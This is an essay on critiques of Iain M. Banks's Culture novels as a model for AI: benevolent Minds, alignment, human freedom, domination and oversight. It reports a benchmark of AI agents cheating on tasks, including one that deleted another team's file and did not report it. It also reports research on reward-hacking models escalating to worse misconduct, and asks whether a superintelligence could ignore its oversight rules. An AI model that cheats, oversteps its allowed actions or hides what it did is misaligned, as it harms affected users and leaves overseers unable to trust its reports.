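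Critics disagree about how Musk can admire the books. Carroll thinks he doesn't understand them. Damien Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, grants that the Culture is the automated luxury Musk describes, but thinks Musk's class prevents him from seeing what else it is. The editorial in SFRA Review's *Summer 2026* (2026) argues instead that the technology billionaires are "excellent readers" who understand the political message, disdain it, and are "looting" the books for what they can use.

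Raven takes a more interesting explanation from an Alan Jacobs essay in *The New Atlantis*, which argues that the Culture is a liberal utopia, although most people call it an anarchist one. Raven had wondered for years how left-wing fans and "market-fundamentalist titans" could both hold it up as a model. If Jacobs is right, he says, both groups are closer to the liberal centre, and so to each other, than they like to believe. Raven's argument is about the society in the books, not Banks's own politics.

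The explanation fits Amodei, whose moral reasoning ends in the rule of law and democracy. It fits the Culture slightly less well, because the Culture has no legal code and unelected Minds run its practical affairs. The explanation also leaves out ownership. A socialist and a billionaire can both want plenty and personal freedom but disagree about who should own the machines that provide them. In the Culture, the most intelligent machines are citizens whom nobody owns.

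Musk has not resolved this difference. He told Minton Beddoes that it would be vain to think he could control an AI much smarter than he is, but for now he defends his voting control of SpaceX. When the company went public in June 2026, his fortune passed $1.1 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether money was losing its value just as he was becoming a multi-trillionaire, Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much." The irony makes Musk a less credible guide to the Culture, but it is no reason to reject a society without money.

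### Special Circumstances as an excuse

Boucher and McAvan make the more serious charge that technology leaders face a contradiction between the upheaval they expect from AI in the short term and the leisure and plenty they promise in the long term. Some projections cited in the article have 30 to 40 per cent of white-collar workers losing their jobs within a decade. The Culture gives these leaders an attractive picture of the long term, and the example of SC, its covert branch, suggests that a clever few may do wrong to bring it about. Boucher and McAvan compare this to the "state of exception" described by the jurist Carl Schmitt, in which a ruler declares an emergency and suspends the ordinary rules.

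Boucher and McAvan give little evidence about what these readers take from Banks. None of the statements they quote from Amodei, Hassabis or Musk mentions SC. They also write that Amodei thinks the Culture's values win because AI cuts short competition and violence, whereas Amodei credits the moral decisions and says AI speeds up the process. They say that the books do not determine what technology leaders do, and that a reader alert to Banks's irony would find less in them to justify manipulation.

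But Musk did say something close to what they describe. When Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had recently put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, he replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he saw no way to stop AI. He added that he sometimes thought that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for all. He also proposed that rival companies test each other's models before release, so he did not dismiss the danger, but most people who would bear the risk have had no say in it.

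Special Circumstances (SC) is part of Banks's Culture, so the charge applies to the idea as well as its admirers. But someone could want the Culture's domestic life without its covert operations, as the Peace Faction did. Anyone who cites SC to excuse harm done by an AI company also has a weaker case than SC, because in the novels SC defends itself with a long record of successful interventions, while a company that promises a future like the Culture has only a forecast.

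### The promised abundance

Ferguson identifies four assumptions behind the novels: AI produces limitless abundance, its priorities match those of many humanoid species, intergalactic travel is possible, and the universe holds many civilizations. He thinks the last two probably require breaking the laws of physics, and he calls the first two "very unlikely". A Culture-like future on Earth would need only the first two. Ferguson also objects to Banks's politics and finds the dialogue hard to take seriously, but neither objection affects whether the Culture is a good goal.

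Musk argues that enough sufficiently intelligent robots would create a "quasi-infinite economy", in which prices would fall because the supply of goods would grow faster than the supply of money. For example, if output rose by 1,000 per cent, to eleven times its present level, while the government increased the money supply to five times its present level, the average price would fall to 5/11, or about 45 per cent, of what it is now. This assumes that people would spend each dollar about as often as they do today.

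But individual prices can differ greatly from the average. Responding to an earlier version of Musk's prediction, Salon (2025) objected that nobody explains how people will get the things that machines "can't conjure from thin air". For example, the invented economy would have five times as much money but no more coastline, so the price of a house by the sea could rise sharply while nearly everything else became cheap. Banks's Culture solves this problem by building Orbitals, which provide new land. Musk expects money to stop mattering by 2036, and people are unlikely to have built an Orbital by then.

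People who no longer earn wages also need money to buy even cheap goods, and Musk relies on the government to pay them a "universal high income". In the Culture, nobody has to pay for anything. Ferguson's doubt about abundance therefore applies to Musk's timetable and to how the gains are shared, but it does not make the Culture less desirable if people could reach it.

His doubt about the machines' priorities is harder to answer, because the Culture would not be worth wanting without friendly Minds. Banks could simply write them as friendly. Musk thinks AI should above all seek the truth and be curious, and that such an AI would "foster humanity". Asked about control, he said people should try to give AI good values and make it care about humans. "I think it probably will be," he added.

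## Objections to rule by benevolent Minds

In Banks's Culture novels, the Minds care about humans and run nearly everything. Critics ask why the Minds are benevolent, what is left for humans to do, and whether people can be free under rulers they cannot remove.

### Why are the Minds good?

One answer in the novels is that a Mind is too intelligent to be cruel. The philosopher Richard Swinburne makes a more careful argument of this kind about God (Luck, 2024, *Freedom, AI and God*). An all-knowing being would know which action is morally best, and a perfectly free being would have no irrational urges to do anything else. A being with both properties would therefore always do the best thing.

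The argument assumes that there are moral facts for a clever being to discover, and that knowing them is enough to make it act on them. Sparrow retells Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, which gives a reason to doubt this, in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). People build a superintelligent AI to make paperclips, and it uses the people as raw material. Such a machine could be cleverer than anyone alive and still care only about paperclips.

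The second answer in the novels is that Minds inherit the values of the society that builds them. In *Look to Windward*, an AI built without any such values Sublimes at once, leaving the physical universe, so every Mind that stays has taken something from its makers. This is hard to reconcile with the first answer. If intelligence were enough to make a machine good, an AI without inherited values ought to stay and help.

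In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, the pseudonymous blogger Boris the Brave (2025) deliberately reads the books against their obvious meaning. The blogger points out that many superintelligences outside the Culture do not share its values, so intelligence cannot explain the Minds' kindness. *Matter* includes an example, the Iln machine, which is clever but still tries to destroy Sursamen.

The objection works against the first answer but not the second, because machines built by other societies should inherit other values. Rogue Minds are a bigger problem. In *Excession*, a few of the Culture's own Minds drift so far from its values that the others destroy them. Boris the Brave concludes that the Minds have not solved alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims and conduct match what people want or what is good. The Minds either cannot inspect one another well enough to catch a bad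 one before it acts, or choose not to.

The Culture can survive a rogue Mind because it has so many others. Suppose that one Mind in 100,000 went rogue each century. A Culture with a million Minds would have about ten rogues a century, and each would face hundreds of thousands of loyal Minds. People who built a single superintelligence with the same odds would probably get a kind one, but they would have no defence if it went rogue.

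Present-day AI offers a little evidence on whether ability guarantees good conduct. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%.

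Small differences in the ranking may mean little. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between top and bottom is far too wide to be chance, so capable models clearly differ in how they behave. Faisal also reports Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. This suggests that a machine's character depends on how people make it, which fits the novels' second answer.

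None of this shows how a superintelligence would behave, because these models are far less capable than a Mind and cheating on a task is very different from wanting to rule. Greater ability might make models more honest, or only make their cheating harder to detect.

### What is left for humans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity, thinks the Minds spoil the Culture even if they are as good as Banks says. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he calls Banks "the one to beat" among writers of utopias, but he finds life in the Culture neither challenging nor surprising. Its people play very complicated games with no lasting consequences. If they want something, they ask a Mind. They don't grow wiser with age, and after about four hundred years they choose to die.

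Yudkowsky's main complaint compares the Culture's Minds to Aslan, the great lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help Aslan to defeat the White Witch, but he musters the armies before the children arrive and defeats her himself, so they are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan, because the children could then lead the armies.

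He then asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer the same wealth, health and freedom without any Minds to take over "the role of main character". He argues that the humans "need to be needed" and that the Minds do not need them. He would either keep superintelligences away from people like us or create people with different emotions, who would not mind being overshadowed.

The Culture's own solution is good works, which *Consider Phlebas* calls the "sole justification" for its people's easy lives. Yudkowsky considers this unstable. He argues that good lives need no further justification, and that the Culture should change any lives that aren't good. Rescuing people cannot give life a lasting purpose either, because the rescuers might eventually run out of people to rescue, and the Minds could do the work faster and better anyway.

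He would prefer humans to become more intelligent first, at a pace that suits them, and then decide what other minds to create. Any superintelligence built before then should, if possible, not be conscious. The destiny in his title is the creation of a new kind of conscious being. This is a huge step that nobody can undo, and he thinks it would be wrong for him to take it on everyone's behalf.

*Matter* partly answers him, because Anaplian, who was born human, saves Sursamen after the *Liveware Problem* fails to, though she needs SC's antimatter to do it. Boris the Brave calls SC "a sham" because the Minds could make avatars more effective than any of its human agents, and an avatar could presumably have carried the same antimatter.

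A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recalled a better answer from *Look to Windward*. A famous composer asks a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. The Mind could do so easily, but it tells him that this takes nothing away from what he has done, and that people still climb mountains they could reach by helicopter. Another commenter pointed out that people still play competitive chess although computers beat them. These are good reasons to think that art and sport would survive, but they are less reassuring to someone who wants to cure a disease or end a war, because then the result matters more than who achieves it.

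Other readers defended the Minds as protectors. One argued that people hungry for power have destroyed many civilizations, and that humans need something like the Minds to protect them from such "usurpers and barbarians". The Sarl did need protection from tyl Loesp. But a protector could stop murderers and leave everything else to people, so this argument supports a much smaller role than the one the Minds have.

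Yudkowsky's alternative has a similar difficulty. A reader objected that somebody would want to become a Mind at once and would then overshadow everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could make time pass at different speeds for different people, so that their abilities grew at the same pace. That would prevent the overshadowing, but only by giving a machine more control over people's lives than the Minds usually exercise.

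Banks said that he would gladly live in the Culture, which is unsurprising because he invented it to suit himself. But Yudkowsky's case also rests on what people would prefer, and one commenter complained that Yudkowsky was merely stating his own intuitions. The two men were making different comparisons, though, and a person could prefer the Culture to life on Earth today, as Banks did, and still prefer an equally comfortable world without Minds to the Culture.

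### Are the Culture's citizens free?

Boris the Brave accepts that the citizens are comfortable but suspects that the Minds have made them easy to satisfy. The Culture has several thousand times as many people as Earth, from several species, yet nearly all of them share the same values. Even Gurgeh, the misfit hero of *The Player of Games*, shares most of them. The Culture apparently has no sociopaths and has to recruit an outsider when it needs one. Nobody uses its limitless resources to raise an army of clones. On this reading, the Minds must have shaped the population, either with very subtle propaganda or, more probably, by altering its genes.

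*The Player of Games* gives some support to the charge of propaganda. The Culture designed its language, Marain, to encourage its own values. When Gurgeh has gone a long time in Azad without speaking Marain, the drone travelling with him notices that he is changing and wants him to speak it again.

Boris the Brave also argues that the Minds' own values never change. A Mind that came to disagree with the rest could predict that it would lose a fight, so it would either behave itself or leave. The older Minds would therefore stay in power through strength and surveillance. The result would be value lock-in, in which one set of values persists for the long term and later generations cannot change it. The post uses this to explain some of the Culture's odd habits, such as its refusal to Sublime when other civilizations at its level do.

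One commenter on the post replied that the Culture is more varied than this, and recalled two groups in *Look to Windward* who argue for centuries about a huge cable-car system. That dispute is hardly about basic values. The Peace Faction is a better example, because it broke away over the use of force and came to no harm. The Zetetic Elench in *Excession* have also left, because they want contact with other civilizations to change them. People who can leave with their values intact are freer than the dystopian reading suggests. But if dissenters keep leaving, the Culture itself may change very little.

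Some lasting values are worth having, such as the rejection of slavery, which few people would want each generation to reconsider. Locking in a rule is more troubling when the people who live under it had no part in choosing it and cannot change it. The Culture's citizens can vote on anything, which should protect them unless the Minds have shaped what they want to vote for.

Boris the Brave refuses to explain anything in the books by the needs of the story, which makes the interpretation more entertaining but weaker as evidence. Banks had a few hundred pages to portray trillions of people, and he set most of his plots outside the Culture. The Culture's citizens may seem alike only because he never needed to describe those who differ.

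Even so, the post identifies a real problem in judging such a society. People whose rulers had designed them to be happy would say they were happy, just as well-governed people would, so an outsider could not tell the two apart by asking them. The outsider would need to know how the Minds raise children and alter genes, and would probably have to get that information from the Minds.

### Rulers nobody can remove

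Sparrow thinks that people under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree even if it never manipulated them. He begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we are lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow doesn't mention Banks or the Culture, but Banks also used the word "pets" for the humans aboard Culture ships.

Sparrow's argument comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that freedom means the absence of domination. Pettit says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when the party interfering does not have to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. Democratic laws restrict people without dominating them, because citizens can challenge the laws and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. A kind dictator may interfere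 less than a democracy does, but he still dominates his subjects because they can do as they please only while he allows it.

The Minds appear to fit this definition. Citizens may vote, but nobody could force a Hub to carry out the result. Citizens' privacy depends on the Minds' good manners. In *Excession*, a ship called the *Grey Area* reads people's thoughts without permission, and the other Minds shun it in disgust. Minds do restrain one another, sometimes by force, but humans then rely on some Minds to protect them from others.

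Someone might reply that a Mind would never want to abuse its power. Sparrow thinks that even an AI guaranteed never to want to harm us would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to, though he admits that this case pushes ideas about freedom "to their limits". His view seems too strict. If the guarantee were perfect, harm would be no more likely than if the AI were powerless, and it is hard to see what people would have lost. But nobody is likely to have a perfect guarantee, and the Culture doesn't have one, since some of its Minds go rogue.

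Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye, whereas people under someone else's power learn to flatter and avoid giving offence. Sparrow expects humans to pander to a superintelligence as dogs do to their owners. Culture people in the novels mostly don't, and Anaplian is openly impatient with the smugger Minds. They seem free by this test, but it is reliable only if people can usually tell when someone dominates them, and citizens whom the Minds had shaped might not be able to.

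Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but doubts that this must be bad. God would also dominate us by Sparrow's tests, since nobody can overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Anyone who finds Sparrow convincing should therefore hope that God does not exist, and Luck expects many people to resist that conclusion.

Luck then compares two futures. In both, humans grow rich and decadent with the help of a friendly AI and decide to attack every alien civilization that might one day threaten them. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, so the attack goes ahead and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, although the humans in it are less free. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while something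 is ready to stop them when it is right to do so.

The example is persuasive about attacks on other people, but most of what the Minds control harms nobody. A machine strong enough to stop a war could also run everything else, and Luck does not explain how to limit it to stopping wars. Luck also compares the AI to parents, who need some power over their children to care for them properly. But parents expect their children to grow up, and the Culture's humans never become the Minds' equals. If people grew in intelligence, as Yudkowsky wishes, this kind of domination could at least end.

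Luck extends the argument to advanced aliens who would interfere with humanity only when it was right to do so, and finds it suspiciously self-centred to wish that no such aliens existed. The Sarl live under several civilizations with complete power over them, and only some of these are kind. The king's murder shows why the Sarl might want a benevolent power above them, but they would still have to work out which civilization was benevolent. Luck is also not confident that even a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

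### Machines under human oversight

The Minds answer to no human, whereas AI companies say they want their models to remain under human oversight. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation" of its approach.

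Another of the five values is human agency, which means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that people in the Culture ask a Mind for whatever they want. An AI that followed the document would carry out human decisions, whereas the Minds make many decisions themselves.

Sparrow discusses a similar proposal, in which humans make the laws and AI carries them out. He agrees that AI can serve as a tool in this way, but doubts that the arrangement would last with a superintelligence, because people could not enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave, but a machine far cleverer than its overseers might follow it only as long as it chose to.

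Human oversight also raises the question of which humans should do the overseeing. OpenAI sets boundaries in its Model Spec, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. A user who dislikes a boundary can complain or go to a competitor, but cannot vote to change it. If one company controlled a superintelligence, everyone else might depend on that company as much as the Culture's citizens depend on the Minds, and the company might be less kind than the Minds are.

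The machines' freedom is also at stake. Sparrow sees "a profound tension between AI's freedom and our own". OpenAI's approach resolves this tension in favour of humans, which is easy to defend if the models are tools. But the Minds are persons and citizens of the Culture, and a rule that made them serve human intentions would look to them like slavery.
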